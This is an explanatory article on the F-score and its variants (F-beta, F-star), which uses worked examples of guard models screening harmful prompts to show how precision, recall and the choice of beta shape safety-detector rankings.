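# The F-score as a measure of detection, and its limits for safety decisions

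## The four outcomes of a detector and the rates computed from them

The F-score, or F-measure, is a number between 0 and 1 that summarises how well a classifier picks out the cases someone is looking for. It is an average of two rates, precision and recall. It was first used in the 1970s to judge document search systems, and researchers in medicine, computer vision and language processing later adopted it. AI developers now use it to rank detectors, which are classifiers that screen prompts and AI models' replies for harmful content. Many detectors are guard models, which are language models trained or prompted to label text as safe or unsafe.

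A detector becomes a safeguard when its flags trigger an action, such as refusing a request or sending it to a human reviewer. It can then err by passing something harmful or by flagging something harmless. These two errors usually hurt different people, so a safety team needs to know how many of each to expect. The F-score and its alternatives all use counts of these errors.

### From scores to counts

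Most detectors first compute a score for each case, often an estimated probability that the case is harmful. They then flag the case if its score meets a threshold and pass it otherwise. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes about the simplest version, a filter that blocks any prompt whose estimated probability of harm reaches the threshold and allows the rest.

Real systems can have more than one score or more than two possible actions. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that computes fourteen scores for every message, one for each category of harm, such as fraud or self-harm. By default it flags a message when any score reaches 0.5. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a guard for Bangla-language prompts that refuses a prompt if its unsafe score is at least 0.43, sends it to review if the classifier is too uncertain about it, and allows the rest. Before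 counting this guard's errors, an evaluator has to decide whether a prompt sent to review counts as flagged.

Evaluators measure a detector by running it on a test set of cases already labeled "harmful" or "harmless". Each case then has one of four outcomes. A true positive is a harmful case that the detector flags, and a false negative, or miss, is a harmful case that it doesn't flag. A false positive is a harmless case that it flags, and a true negative is a harmless case that it doesn't flag.

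Take a detector, Detector A, and a test set of 1,000 prompts, 300 of them harmful and 700 harmless:

| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 250 true positives | 100 false positives | 350 |
| Passed | 50 false negatives | 600 true negatives | 650 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The numbers come from an example in *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023), with prompts in place of the paper's unnamed objects.

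The counts are only as accurate as the labels. For the AI responses in their test set, Ovalle and colleagues used the majority vote of three language models as the correct label. They labelled their training data with a separate jury of models, which agreed with the majority vote of human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. With disagreement on that scale, some of the "errors" in a table like the one above may be cases where the detector was right and the label was wrong.

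### The rates and who needs them

Each of the usual rates divides one part of the table by another.

| Rate | Definition | Detector A |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | harmful cases as a share of all cases | 300 / 1,000 = 30% |
| Recall | flagged harmful cases as a share of all harmful cases | 250 / 300 = 0.833 |
| Precision | flagged harmful cases as a share of all flagged cases | 250 / 350 = 0.714 |
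| False positive rate | flagged harmless cases as a share of all harmless cases | 100 / 700 = 14.3% |
| Specificity | passed harmless cases as a share of all harmless cases | 600 / 700 = 85.7% |
| Accuracy | correct decisions as a share of all cases | 850 / 1,000 = 85% |

Someone who could be hurt by a miss should look at recall, the share of harmful cases that the detector catches. Detector A catches five in six, so its miss rate, which is one minus recall, is 16.7%. For example, *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations about mental health, counted a failure when clinicians had confirmed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury but neither the classifier's banner nor the model had offered the person crisis resources.

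Recall is also the hardest of these rates to measure once a detector is in use, because nobody normally looks at the cases it passes. The mental-health researchers had clinicians review a random sample of 600 conversations, and could still only report an upper bound on misses. If a random sample of *n* cases contains no misses, then with 95% confidence misses make up less than about 3/*n* of all cases, which for 600 is 0.5%. Because this is a share of all conversations, not just harmful ones, it provides little information about recall. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a detector that missed every harmful conversation would still meet the bound.

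A user with a harmless prompt worries instead that the detector will wrongly block it. The false positive rate measures the chance of this, which is one in seven for Detector A. Specificity is the share of harmless prompts that get through, or one minus the false positive rate.

Precision matters to the reviewer who reads the flags because it determines how much of their time goes to false alarms. Of Detector A's 350 flags, 250 are correct and 100 are false alarms.

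Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because the same 100 false positives lower precision and raise the false positive rate. But precision is a share of all alerts, while the false positive rate is a share of all actual negatives, which can be a far larger number. London's Metropolitan Police reported a false alert rate of 0.0003% from more than three million faces scanned by its live facial recognition cameras, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The British Transport Police had about the same rate in a trial at London stations, with one false alert in over 330,000 faces. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) points out that this was the only alert of the trial. Precision was therefore zero, and an officer who acted on the alert would have been wrong, even though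 a passer-by had almost no chance of causing a false alert.

Inconsistent terms add to the confusion. *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) lists the many names in use. Recall is also called sensitivity, hit rate and true positive rate, and precision is also called positive predictive value. Some people use "false positive rate" for one minus precision, the share of flags that are wrong. For Detector A that figure is 28.6%, twice the 14.3% in the table. A reader who sees a false positive rate in a product announcement needs to know what the developer divided by.

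The rates also differ in how well they carry over from a test set to real traffic. Recall uses only harmful cases and the false positive rate only harmless ones, so changing the mix of the two affects neither rate, provided the cases themselves stay similar. Precision uses both and depends heavily on prevalence. For example, *SITO* (2026), an outside test of a commercial text-safety service, found that in English the service missed about one in nine harmful cases and flagged only 1.3% of harmless ones. But it calculated that if 1% of traffic were harmful, only 18–36% of flags would be correct in the three categories of harm with any false positives.

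### Why accuracy fails when harm is rare

Accuracy seems like a natural summary because it uses all four counts and a figure like "85% correct" is easy to understand. Its complement, the error rate, has long been the standard way to report results. Hand and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which about 97% of reported performance results were error rates.

Accuracy can mislead when harm is rare, as it usually is. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is harmful. A detector that passes every prompt is right about the other 999, so its accuracy is 99.9%, but its recall is zero. Detector A, with the same recall and false positive rate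 as before, would have an accuracy of only 85.7% on this traffic, so choosing by accuracy would mean picking the detector that passes everything.

Murphy (1996) describes an early case of this problem in meteorology in *The Finley Affair*. In 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published an experiment in forecasting tornadoes, in which 96.6% of 2,803 forecasts were correct. Two months later G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time.

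*Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, gives the counts behind the paradox. Of 51 tornadoes, Finley forecast 28 and missed 23. He also raised 72 false alarms, which brings his errors to 95. Gilbert's rule makes only 51 errors, but all of them are missed tornadoes. The rule has the higher accuracy because accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed tornado equally. Finley's recall of 55% and precision of 28% give a fairer picture of his work, which was mediocre but not worthless.

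High accuracy can mislead even when a detector classifies most cases of both classes correctly. Hand and colleagues imagine a fraud detector that correctly classifies 99% of fraudulent card transactions and 99% of legitimate ones. Its accuracy is 99% no matter how common fraud is. But if one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent, 91% of the transactions it flags are legitimate, so investigators would spend most of their time on honest customers. In its introductory machine learning course, Google tells students to avoid accuracy for imbalanced datasets, in which one class is much larger than the other.

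### Moving the threshold

These figures all describe the detector at one threshold, which the operator can usually change. Lowering it reduces misses but increases false positives. In the test by Ovalle and colleagues, Iris Content Guard caught 1,162 of 1,479 harmful requests with the threshold set to flag at most 5% of the 1,716 safe ones. With the limit raised to 10%, it caught 1,310, which is 148 more, but also wrongly flagged roughly 86 more safe requests. OpenAI accepts the same tradeoff for rare mental-health emergencies, writing that "we have to tolerate some false positives" to get useful recall.

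As the threshold falls, recall can only rise or stay the same, because every case above the old threshold is also above the new one. Precision may move either way, as Christen and colleagues explain. Suppose that a slightly lower threshold leads Detector A to flag 20 more prompts. Precision rises from 0.714 to 0.724 if 18 of them are harmful, but falls to 0.689 if only 5 are. It rises when the newly flagged prompts contain a larger share of harmful ones than the earlier flags did, and falls when they contain a smaller share. When harmful cases are a small minority, precision generally falls as the threshold does.

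### Why people want a single number

Recall and the false positive rate together fully describe a detector's results on a given test set. Every detector is tested on the same 300 harmful and 700 harmless prompts, so all four counts can be calculated from these two rates. But the two rates often don't determine how detectors should be ranked. If a rival to Detector A misses more harmful prompts but blocks fewer harmless ones, neither is better until someone decides how much a miss matters compared with a false positive. Reducing the four counts to a single number gives a ranking, and Hand and colleagues give this as the reason for doing so.

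Developers of guard models often use such a figure. *GLiGuard* (2026) ranks a small guard model against much larger ones by average F1, the most common form of the F-score. The small model's average for harmful prompts is 87.7 out of 100, against 89.4 for the best model in the comparison. Its developers also tried several rules for combining the model's signals into a verdict and kept the one with the best average F1. A single figure also fits easily into a headline or an abstract. Ovalle and colleagues begin the results in their abstract with the F1 of Iris Content Guard, 88.8% on requests and 89.0% on responses, and then report how much harm it catches at a fixed rate of false positives.

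## How the F-score combines precision and recall

F1, the score in these rankings, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. To get a harmonic mean, take the reciprocal of each number, average the reciprocals, and take the reciprocal of the result. With P for precision and R for recall:

F1 = 2 / (1/P + 1/R)

Detector A flagged 350 prompts, and 250 of them were harmful, so 1/P is 350/250, or 1.4 flags for every harmful prompt caught. There were 300 harmful prompts in total, so 1/R is 300/250, or 1.2 harmful prompts in the test set for every one caught. The average of 1.4 and 1.2 is 1.3, and F1 is 1/1.3, or 0.769.

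Multiplying the top and bottom of the formula by PR gives the version that most people use:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A third version skips the rates and uses the counts. Write TP for true positives, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives. Then 1/P is (TP + FP)/TP and 1/R is (TP + FN)/TP, and the formula becomes:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For Detector A, this is 500/(500 + 100 + 50), which is again 0.769. The denominator also equals the number of harmful prompts plus the number of flagged prompts, 300 + 350.

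The count version of F1 gives a score even when precision is undefined. Gilbert's rule of always forecasting "no tornado" raises no alarms, so its precision is 0/0, but its F1 is 0/51, or 0. Finley's forecasts have an F1 of 56/151, or 0.37. They score higher than Gilbert's rule on F1, despite scoring lower on accuracy, because the F1 formula leaves out true negatives, including Finley's 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado.

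### Why the smaller rate dominates

The harmonic mean of two numbers is closer to the smaller one. The table compares it with the ordinary (arithmetic) mean and with the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product. In every row the two rates add to 1.

| Precision and recall, in either order | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
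| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.500 | 0.458 | 0.420 |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.320 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.180 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.099 | 0.020 |

The last row shows roughly what a detector scores if it flags almost everything when one prompt in 100 is harmful. Its recall is nearly perfect, but only about one in 100 of its flags is correct. Its arithmetic mean is about the same as that of a detector that catches half of the harmful prompts and is right half the time when it flags one. Its F1 is close to zero, and higher recall could not change that, because F1 is never more than twice the smaller of precision and recall.

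This is the usual reason for using the harmonic mean. Christen and colleagues quote Han and Kamber's data mining textbook, which says that the harmonic mean "discourages a system that sacrifices one measure for another too drastically". When precision and recall are close, the choice of mean hardly matters. For example, Detector A's three means are 0.774, 0.772 and 0.769.

### Van Rijsbergen's argument

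The computer scientist C. J. van Rijsbergen developed the measure for document search. He published the argument in a 1974 paper and repeated it in *Evaluation*, a chapter of his 1979 book *Information Retrieval*. In document search, relevant documents correspond to harmful prompts, and retrieved documents correspond to flagged prompts.

Van Rijsbergen compares the set of relevant documents with the set of retrieved ones. In a perfect search the two sets would be identical, so he measures their mismatch, E, by dividing the number of documents in only one set by the sum of the two sets' sizes. Detector A misses 50 of 300 actual positives, and 100 of its 350 detections are false positives, so its E is 150/(300 + 350), or 0.231. E equals 1 − F1, so a lower E is better.

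Van Rijsbergen thought the measure needed more justification than this picture. He turned to measurement theory, the mathematics of when numbers can represent an ordering. A pair of scales shows which of two objects is heavier before anyone assigns a number to either, but there is no equivalent of the scales for precision and recall. Van Rijsbergen conceded that no pair of precision and recall values is better than another in any absolute sense, and that two pairs may not be comparable. But he thought that stopping there would be admitting defeat, so he postulated an ordering and set out its properties for readers to challenge one by one.

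The ordering has to be a weak order. This means that for any two pairs of precision and recall, either one is better or they are equally good, and that if one pair is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. Precision and recall also have to contribute independently. If a search with precision 0.6 beats one with precision 0.5 when both have a recall of 0.3, a search with precision 0.6 must also beat one with precision 0.5 when both have a recall of 0.9. Four further technical conditions make trade-offs between the two rates consistent with one another, rule out gaps in the scales, and ensure that each rate makes some difference.

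Under these conditions, a theorem guarantees that precision and recall can each be rescaled so that adding the two rescaled values reproduces the ordering. The theorem does not specify the shape of the scales. Adding P and R unchanged would satisfy it, and so would adding their logarithms.

To narrow the choice, van Rijsbergen assumed "decreasing marginal effectiveness", meaning that a user will give up one unit of precision for one more unit of recall, but won't give up a second unit for another. This excludes the plain sum P + R, in which a unit is always worth the same. F1 fits the assumption. Starting from precision and recall of 0.5 each, a system that loses 0.1 of precision has to gain 0.17 of recall to keep its F1 at 0.5. If precision then falls from 0.4 to one third, recall has to rise from 0.67 to 1, its maximum, so F1 can't stay at 0.5 if precision falls any further.

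Van Rijsbergen then proposed reciprocals as the scales because they satisfy these conditions. Other scales satisfy them too, and he said that his model "does not lead to a unique measure". His argument shows that F1 is a reasonable way to rank searches for a certain kind of user, but not that ranking them differently is a mistake.

### F-beta and the meaning of beta

Some users care more about recall than precision, and others the reverse. To allow for this, van Rijsbergen gave the two reciprocals different weights, α for precision and 1 − α for recall:

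F = 1 / (α/P + (1 − α)/R)

He wanted to set the weights with a number β (beta) that would describe a user who attaches "β times as much importance to recall as precision". He defined β as the ratio of recall to precision at which the user would swap a small amount of precision for an equal amount of recall.

The definition explains why β appears squared in the formula. The slope of 1/x is −1/x², so a small increase in precision improves the score in proportion to α/P², and the same increase in recall improves it in proportion to (1 − α)/R². The two are equal when (R/P)² = (1 − α)/α. If this is to happen when R/P equals β, then (1 − α)/α must be β², and α must be 1/(1 + β²). Substituting this gives:

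F-beta = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

The chapter prints the ratio as P/R, but its formula only works with R/P. R/P also makes more sense, because a user who cares more about recall will keep preferring gains in recall until recall is well ahead of precision. With β = 2, a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.8, adding 0.01 to either one raises the score by about 0.0055. With the same β, a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4, a small gain in recall raises the score about 16 times as much as an equal gain in precision.

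In counts, the formula is:

F-beta = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

In the denominator of the F-score, each false negative has β² times the weight of a false positive. An evaluator who chooses F2 because false negatives seem twice as bad as false positives is therefore giving them four times the weight. In F0.5, a false negative has a quarter of the weight of a false positive.

| Score | Calculation for Detector A | Result |
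|---|---|---|
| F0.5 | 312.5 / (312.5 + 0.25 × 50 + 100) | 0.735 |
| F1 | 500 / (500 + 50 + 100) | 0.769 |
| F2 | 1,250 / (1,250 + 4 × 50 + 100) | 0.806 |

Detector A's recall (0.833) is higher than its precision (0.714), so its score rises with β. The score equals precision at β = 0 and approaches recall as β grows. All of these figures describe the same 150 errors, so an F-score means little unless the developer also gives the value of β.

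### Why document search could ignore true negatives

In a search, a true negative is an irrelevant document that the system didn't retrieve. A collection may contain millions of them, and Christen and colleagues point out that nobody may know how many. If a library adds a million irrelevant documents and the system retrieves none of them, F1 stays the same. This is sensible because the person searching is no better or worse off.

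Van Rijsbergen also considered fallout, the information retrieval term for the false positive rate, but saw little reason to prefer it to precision. In a large collection nearly every document is irrelevant, so the denominator of fallout is close to the size of the whole collection. When two systems search the same collection, comparing their fallout therefore amounts to comparing how many irrelevant documents they retrieve, which precision already takes into account.

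The blog post *f measure versus accuracy* (2007) suggests choosing between the two measures for detecting X by whether the "not-X" cases form a meaningful group. Accuracy is the natural measure for telling Coke from one rival drink, even if most of the drinks are Coke, but the F-measure is much more appealing for telling Coke from "anything else". The "not-X" cases also don't form a meaningful group in the task of finding names in text, because it makes no sense to list everything in a sentence that isn't a name.

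Harmless prompts are a less clear case. They are as varied as "anything else", but an operator can count them, and a person is waiting for an answer to each one. Christen and colleagues make a similar point about cancer screening, where healthy patients care a great deal whether the test correctly clears them. They conclude that F1 suits a task only if the negative class is of no interest. *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure* (Hand, Christen and Kirielle, 2020) is more accepting of the F-measure in fraud detection, where the number of unflagged legitimate transactions may be huge, but it also lists medical diagnosis as a field where both classes can matter.

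### How the measure got its name

In 1992, the Fourth Message Understanding Conference (MUC-4) extended van Rijsbergen's measure beyond document search. It evaluated 17 competing systems that read news articles about terrorism in Latin America and filled in templates with details such as the type of incident and its targets. Recall was the share of the expected answers that a system got right, and precision was the share of its answers that were right.

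The organisers wanted to rank the systems. Sundheim wrote in *Overview of the Fourth Message Understanding Evaluation and Conference* that at the previous conference there had been "no scientific grounds" for placing a system with 50% recall and 50% precision above one with 30% recall and 70% precision. The F-measure ranks the balanced system higher, with 0.50 against 0.42, and Sundheim called it "scientifically sound". In *MUC-4 Evaluation Metrics*, Chinchor compared the balanced system with one at 20% recall and 80% precision, and wrote that the balanced system's higher score "is exactly what we want from a single measure".

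That was a good reason for the organisers to choose it, but the choice was still a preference. Van Rijsbergen had said that no absolute ordering of precision and recall pairs exists, and had assumed one to proceed. A customer who needed a few reliable facts might well have preferred the system with 80% precision.

MUC-4 allowed for different needs by reporting the F-measure three times, with β at 1, 0.5 and 2. In Chinchor's sample report, the three scores are 69.5, 69.2 and 69.8. They are so close because the system's precision and recall were almost equal, in which case the choice of β makes little difference.

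The F-score seems to have got its letter by mistake. Christen and colleagues repeat a 2007 account by Sasaki, who attributed it to David Lewis, a member of the MUC-4 programme committee. According to Lewis, the organisers mistook a different function called F in van Rijsbergen's book for the definition of the measure. The book's F combines precision and recall into a value called E, which is lower for better searches. Today's F-score is one minus the book's F.

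The organisers made error rates their official metrics the following year (Chinchor and Sundheim, *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*), but the F-measure had already begun to spread. According to Sebastiani, F1 gradually replaced accuracy over about two decades as the standard measure of two-class classification in search, machine learning, data mining and language processing. Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?*, estimate that about 10% of the papers accepted at CVPR 2025, a major computer vision conference, use or mention it. Yet Christen and colleagues found that many papers give no reason for using the F-measure, or only that it is common in their field.

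### The dispute over the harmonic mean

If one detector has both higher precision and higher recall than another, any sensible average of the two rates will rank it higher. The choice of average matters only when precision and recall rank the detectors differently. In 53 sets of about 60 image-processing methods each, Piérard and colleagues found that precision and recall ranked 62% of pairs the same way on average. The ranking of the other 38% depends on how the evaluator combines the two rates.

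Christen and colleagues think the case for the harmonic mean is weak. Van Rijsbergen's assumption of decreasing marginal effectiveness requires curves of a certain shape, but the geometric mean also produces them. Researchers already use the geometric mean of precision and recall as the Fowlkes–Mallows index. The assumption gives no reason to average reciprocals, as the harmonic mean does, rather than logarithms, as the geometric mean does, so the choice "seems arbitrary".

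Christen and colleagues also object that F1 can't be interpreted as a probability, even though it averages precision and recall, which each estimate one. They compare it to a student's grade point average, which is a useful summary but, unlike height or weight, doesn't measure a property that exists independently of the formula.

A further objection comes from rewriting F1 as an ordinary weighted average of precision and recall, in which the weight on recall is P/(P + R). For Detector A, the weights are 0.462 on recall and 0.538 on precision. For a detector with higher precision than recall, more than half of the weight would be on recall. The relative importance of the two rates therefore depends on which detector is being tested, when it should depend on what the detector is for. Christen and colleagues suggest that evaluators choose fixed weights instead, with one half each as the default.

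This last objection is less damaging than it looks, because Van Rijsbergen assumes that users value extra recall less when recall is already high, so the weights have to shift. Fixed weights suit someone who rejects that assumption, but they bring back the problem in the first table, where a detector with 0.99 recall and 0.01 precision scores 0.5. The disagreement is about whether a very high value of one rate can make up for a very low value of the other. High recall seems unlikely to make up for low precision in a safeguard that flags nearly everything.

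Piérard and colleagues provide a newer defence of F-beta. They show that, for every value of β, it satisfies all the axioms that their group's *Foundations of the Theory of Performance-Based Ranking* (2024) says any ranking of classifiers by performance should satisfy. The arithmetic and geometric means of precision and recall do not satisfy all of them.

Using a mean other than the harmonic mean can cause problems, as a small example shows. Suppose that on the test set of 1,000 prompts, Detector X flags 100 prompts, all harmful, and Detector Y flags 400, of which 200 are harmful. If an operator tosses a coin for each prompt to decide which detector will screen it, on average the detectors will flag 250 prompts, 150 of them harmful.

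| | Precision | Recall | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector X | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.577 | 0.500 |
| Detector Y | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.577 | 0.571 |
| Coin toss | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.548 | 0.545 |

The coin toss always uses either X or Y, so one would expect it to rank between them. It does by F1, but it ranks below both by the arithmetic and geometric means.

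This answers the objection that the harmonic mean is arbitrary, at least for anyone who accepts the axioms and wants a ranking. It doesn't make F1 interpretable as a probability or give a reason to prefer β = 1 over other values. Piérard and colleagues conclude that F1 is rarely the best compromise between precision and recall.

### F-star, a version with a plain meaning

Hand, Christen and Kirielle responded to the complaint about meaning by transforming the score. Their measure, F-star, is F1/(2 − F1), which in counts is:

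F-star = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Of the 400 prompts that were harmful, flagged or both, Detector A correctly flagged 250, so its F* is 250/400, or 0.625. This is the probability that a prompt picked at random from those 400 is both harmful and flagged. Hand, Christen and Kirielle also mention the transformation F1/(2(1 − F1)), which gives the number of harmful prompts caught per error. For Detector A that is 250/150, or about 1.67, but this figure has no upper limit, and they preferred a measure that stays between 0 and 1.

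F-star always rises when F1 rises, so the two rank detectors identically. Hand, Christen and Kirielle illustrate this with four classifiers on three public datasets. When they plot each classifier's score against the threshold, the curves cross at the same thresholds for both measures.

Both formulas are older than their use for classifiers and have other names. Biologists who compare organisms by the features they share call the F1 formula the Dice or Sørensen–Dice coefficient. The F-star formula is the Jaccard coefficient, called "intersection over union" in image recognition. Its application to precision and recall isn't new either. Van Rijsbergen's chapter includes a measure by Heine, which equals one minus F-star, and one suggested by Vickery in 1965, which equals one minus TP/(TP + 2FP + 2FN).

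F1, F-star and Vickery's measure differ only in how heavily they count errors relative to true positives. Dividing the top and bottom of the F1 formula by two shows that each error has half the weight of a true positive. An error has the same weight as a true positive in F-star, and twice the weight in Vickery's measure. *Foundations of the Theory of Performance-Based Ranking* proves that multiplying the weight of all errors by the same amount never changes the ranking. Changing β instead alters the weight of misses relative to false positives.

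Scores on these measures can't be compared directly with one another. Detector A scores 0.769 on F1, 0.625 on F-star and 0.455 on one minus Vickery's measure, all from the same table of counts. F-star is never higher than the smaller of precision and recall, so a developer who switches to it from F1 will report lower figures for the same detector. F-star is easier to explain than F1, but it ranks detectors in the same order, so it won't help an evaluator who thinks F1 ranks two detectors wrongly.

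## Why equal F-scores can hide different errors

Suppose two more detectors screen the same 1,000 prompts as Detector A. Detector B flags few prompts and Detector C flags many, but both have the same F1 as Detector A.

| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts caught (true positives) | 250 | 195 | 280 |
| Harmful prompts missed (false negatives) | 50 | 105 | 20 |
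| Harmless prompts flagged (false positives) | 100 | 12 | 148 |
| Harmless prompts passed (true negatives) | 600 | 688 | 552 |
| Precision | 0.714 | 0.942 | 0.654 |
| Recall | 0.833 | 0.650 | 0.933 |
| Miss rate | 16.7% | 35.0% | 6.7% |
| False positive rate | 14.3% | 1.7% | 21.1% |
| F1 | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.769 |

The counts come from three tables that Christen and colleagues constructed to have the same F1. Applying them to harmful prompts is only an illustration, and the operators are hypothetical.

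Detectors B and C have equal F1 scores, so F1 can't help an operator choose between them, but they make different errors. Detector B misses more than five times as many harmful prompts as Detector C, while Detector C wrongly flags about twelve times as many harmless ones. If a flag only adds a crisis hotline number to the reply, a false positive barely affects the user and a miss could lead to a death, so the operator should prefer Detector C. If a flag suspends the user's account, the operator might well prefer Detector B.

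The F1 scores are exactly equal because each detector catches five harmful prompts for every three errors it makes (250 to 150, 195 to 117, and 280 to 168). F1 depends only on that ratio, not on whether the errors are misses or false positives.

### The exchange rate between errors

A short calculation gives every combination of errors that leads to the same F1. Write H for the number of harmful prompts in the test set, here 300. Each of them is either caught or missed, so FN = H − TP. Substituting this into the count version of F1 gives:

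F1 = 2TP / (TP + FP + H)

Solving for the number of false positives gives:

FP = k × TP − H, where k = (2 − F1) / F1

All three detectors have an F1 of 10/13, so k is 1.6 and FP = 1.6 × TP − 300. Detector A has 250 true positives and therefore 400 − 300 = 100 false positives. Detector B has 195 true positives and 12 false positives, and Detector C has 280 and 148.

On a graph of false positives against harmful prompts caught, this equation is a straight line. A detector that catches 190 harmful prompts with 4 false positives is near one end, and a detector that catches all 300 with 180 is at the other. Someone who knows only that a detector scored 0.769 on this test set can't tell whether it misses more than a third of the harmful prompts or none of them. Its false positive rate could be anything from under 1% to about 26%.

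The slope of the line, k, is the number of extra false positives that one more caught harmful prompt makes up for. At this score, k is 1.6. Detector C catches 85 more harmful prompts than Detector B and wrongly flags 136 more harmless ones, or 1.6 for each extra catch.

The F1 formula gives a miss and a false positive the same weight, but a detector that catches one more harmful prompt can make more than one extra false positive and keep the same F1. This is because the catch both removes a miss and adds a true positive. If the detector makes three errors for every five catches, the added true positive allows 0.6 more errors and the removed miss allows one more, for a total of 1.6 extra false positives. In general, k, the number of extra false positives that offset one more catch, is one plus the number of errors the detector makes per harmful prompt caught.

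The exchange rate therefore depends on how good the detector already is:

| F1 | False positives offset by one more catch (k) |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5.67 |
| 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 0.769 | 1.60 |
| 0.90 | 1.22 |
| 0.99 | 1.02 |

A developer's early detector might catch 150 of 300 harmful prompts and wrongly flag 150 harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.5. An update that catches 10 more harmful prompts and wrongly flags 20 more harmless ones would raise F1 to 0.508. Suppose that a year later the detector catches 270 of the 300 and wrongly flags 30 harmless prompts, for an F1 of 0.9. An update with the same effect would now lower F1 to 0.889. A developer who follows the score would accept the first update and reject the second, although the harm from each miss and each false positive has not changed.

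Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015), in *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures*, prove that a developer can find the classifier with the best F-score by giving each kind of error a fixed weight and minimising the weighted total. The right weights aren't known in advance, so the developer trains several classifiers with different weights and keeps the one with the highest F-score. *Cost-Sensitive Feature Selection by Optimizing F-Measures* (2019) gives the weight of a miss as 1 + β² − r, where r is the level of the F-score. For F1 this is 2 − r, which falls as the score rises. The weights depend on the score the classifier can reach, not on anyone's judgement of how harmful each error is.

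Under accuracy, one more catch always offsets one more false positive. An operator who decided in advance how many false positives are as bad as one miss would also have a fixed trade-off. On a plot of catches against false positives, a fixed trade-off makes the lines of equally good detectors parallel. Lines of equal F1 have different slopes, so the trade-off changes with the score. For this test set, the lines would all meet, if extended, at zero catches and minus 300 false positives, a point no detector can reach.

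F1 also can't represent the view that a false positive is worse than a miss, because at any score an extra catch makes up for at least one extra false positive. An evaluator who holds that view needs a β below 1.

### The missing true negatives

F1 depends on how a detector handles harmless prompts, even though its formula has no term for true negatives. Critics often list that omission among its main faults. On a fixed test set with 700 harmless prompts, however, the number of true negatives is 700 minus the number of false positives (harmless prompts wrongly flagged), and each false positive lowers F1.

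Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, argues that this defence fails when a detector has no true positives. Sebastiani works through that case in *An Axiomatically Derived Measure for the Evaluation of Classification Algorithms*. A detector that catches nothing has an F1 of zero whether it flags none of the harmless prompts or all of them. This flaw is minor in practice, because nobody would deploy either detector.

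The more serious problem is that F1 is calculated without the number of harmless prompts. Suppose another test set has the same 300 harmful prompts but 70,000 harmless ones, and a detector catches 250 and wrongly flags 100. Its F1 is 0.769, the same as Detector A's, but it wrongly flags one harmless prompt in 700, while Detector A flags one in seven. Users therefore can't estimate from F1 how likely they are to be wrongly blocked.

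Christen and colleagues illustrate the objection with Detectors A and B, which have the same F1 although A passes 86% of harmless prompts and B passes 98%. The pair is a poor illustration because B's F1 does reflect its smaller number of false positives, which raises the score, but its 55 extra misses lower the score back to A's. One kind of error could offset the other in this way even if the formula included true negatives.

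The effect of leaving out true negatives is easier to see if we swap the labels and score each detector on how well it picks out harmless prompts. True negatives then take the place of true positives. Detector B scores 0.922, Detector A 0.889 and Detector C 0.868, so they are no longer tied. The detectors made the same errors as before, and their scores changed only because the evaluator called a different class positive.

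Powers became concerned about this after seeing how developers of language-processing systems raised their F-scores. The word "water" is a noun about 90% of the time and a verb about 10% of the time. A system that labels it a noun every time has a recall of 100% and a precision of 90%, which gives an F1 of 0.947. In 100 uses of the word, a more careful system might recognise 8 of the 10 verbs but mistake 12 of the 90 nouns for verbs. Its F1 would be only 0.918. The first system scores higher even though it can't tell nouns from verbs at all, because correctly recognised verbs are true negatives, which F1 doesn't count directly. Accuracy does count them, but the first system's accuracy is also higher, at 90% to 86%, so adding true negatives to a formula isn't enough to solve the problem.

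### How beta decides the winner

An evaluator who isn't satisfied with a tie can use F-beta with a β other than 1. The three detectors then separate:

| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0.5 | 0.735 | 0.864 | 0.696 |
| F1 | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.769 |
| F2 | 0.806 | 0.693 | 0.860 |

Detector B has by far the highest F0.5 and by far the lowest F2. Its lead disappears at exactly β = 1, a commonly used value, so an evaluator who chose β = 0.99 would rank it first and one who chose β = 1.01 would rank it last.

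Piérard and colleagues give a formula for the β at which any two classifiers swap places in an F-score ranking. For each harmful prompt caught, Detector C has 0.467 more false positives than Detector B (0.529 against 0.062), and B has 0.467 more misses than C (0.538 against 0.071). Dividing the first difference by the second gives β², which here is 1.

These detectors were constructed to have equal F-scores, but the choice of β also strongly affects real comparisons. Piérard and colleagues found that varying β produced 44 different rankings of the 16 entries on a medical imaging challenge's leaderboard. At any β above about 1.5, the ranking was the same as by recall alone. An organiser who chose F2 to favour recall while still counting precision would therefore have got a ranking unaffected by precision.

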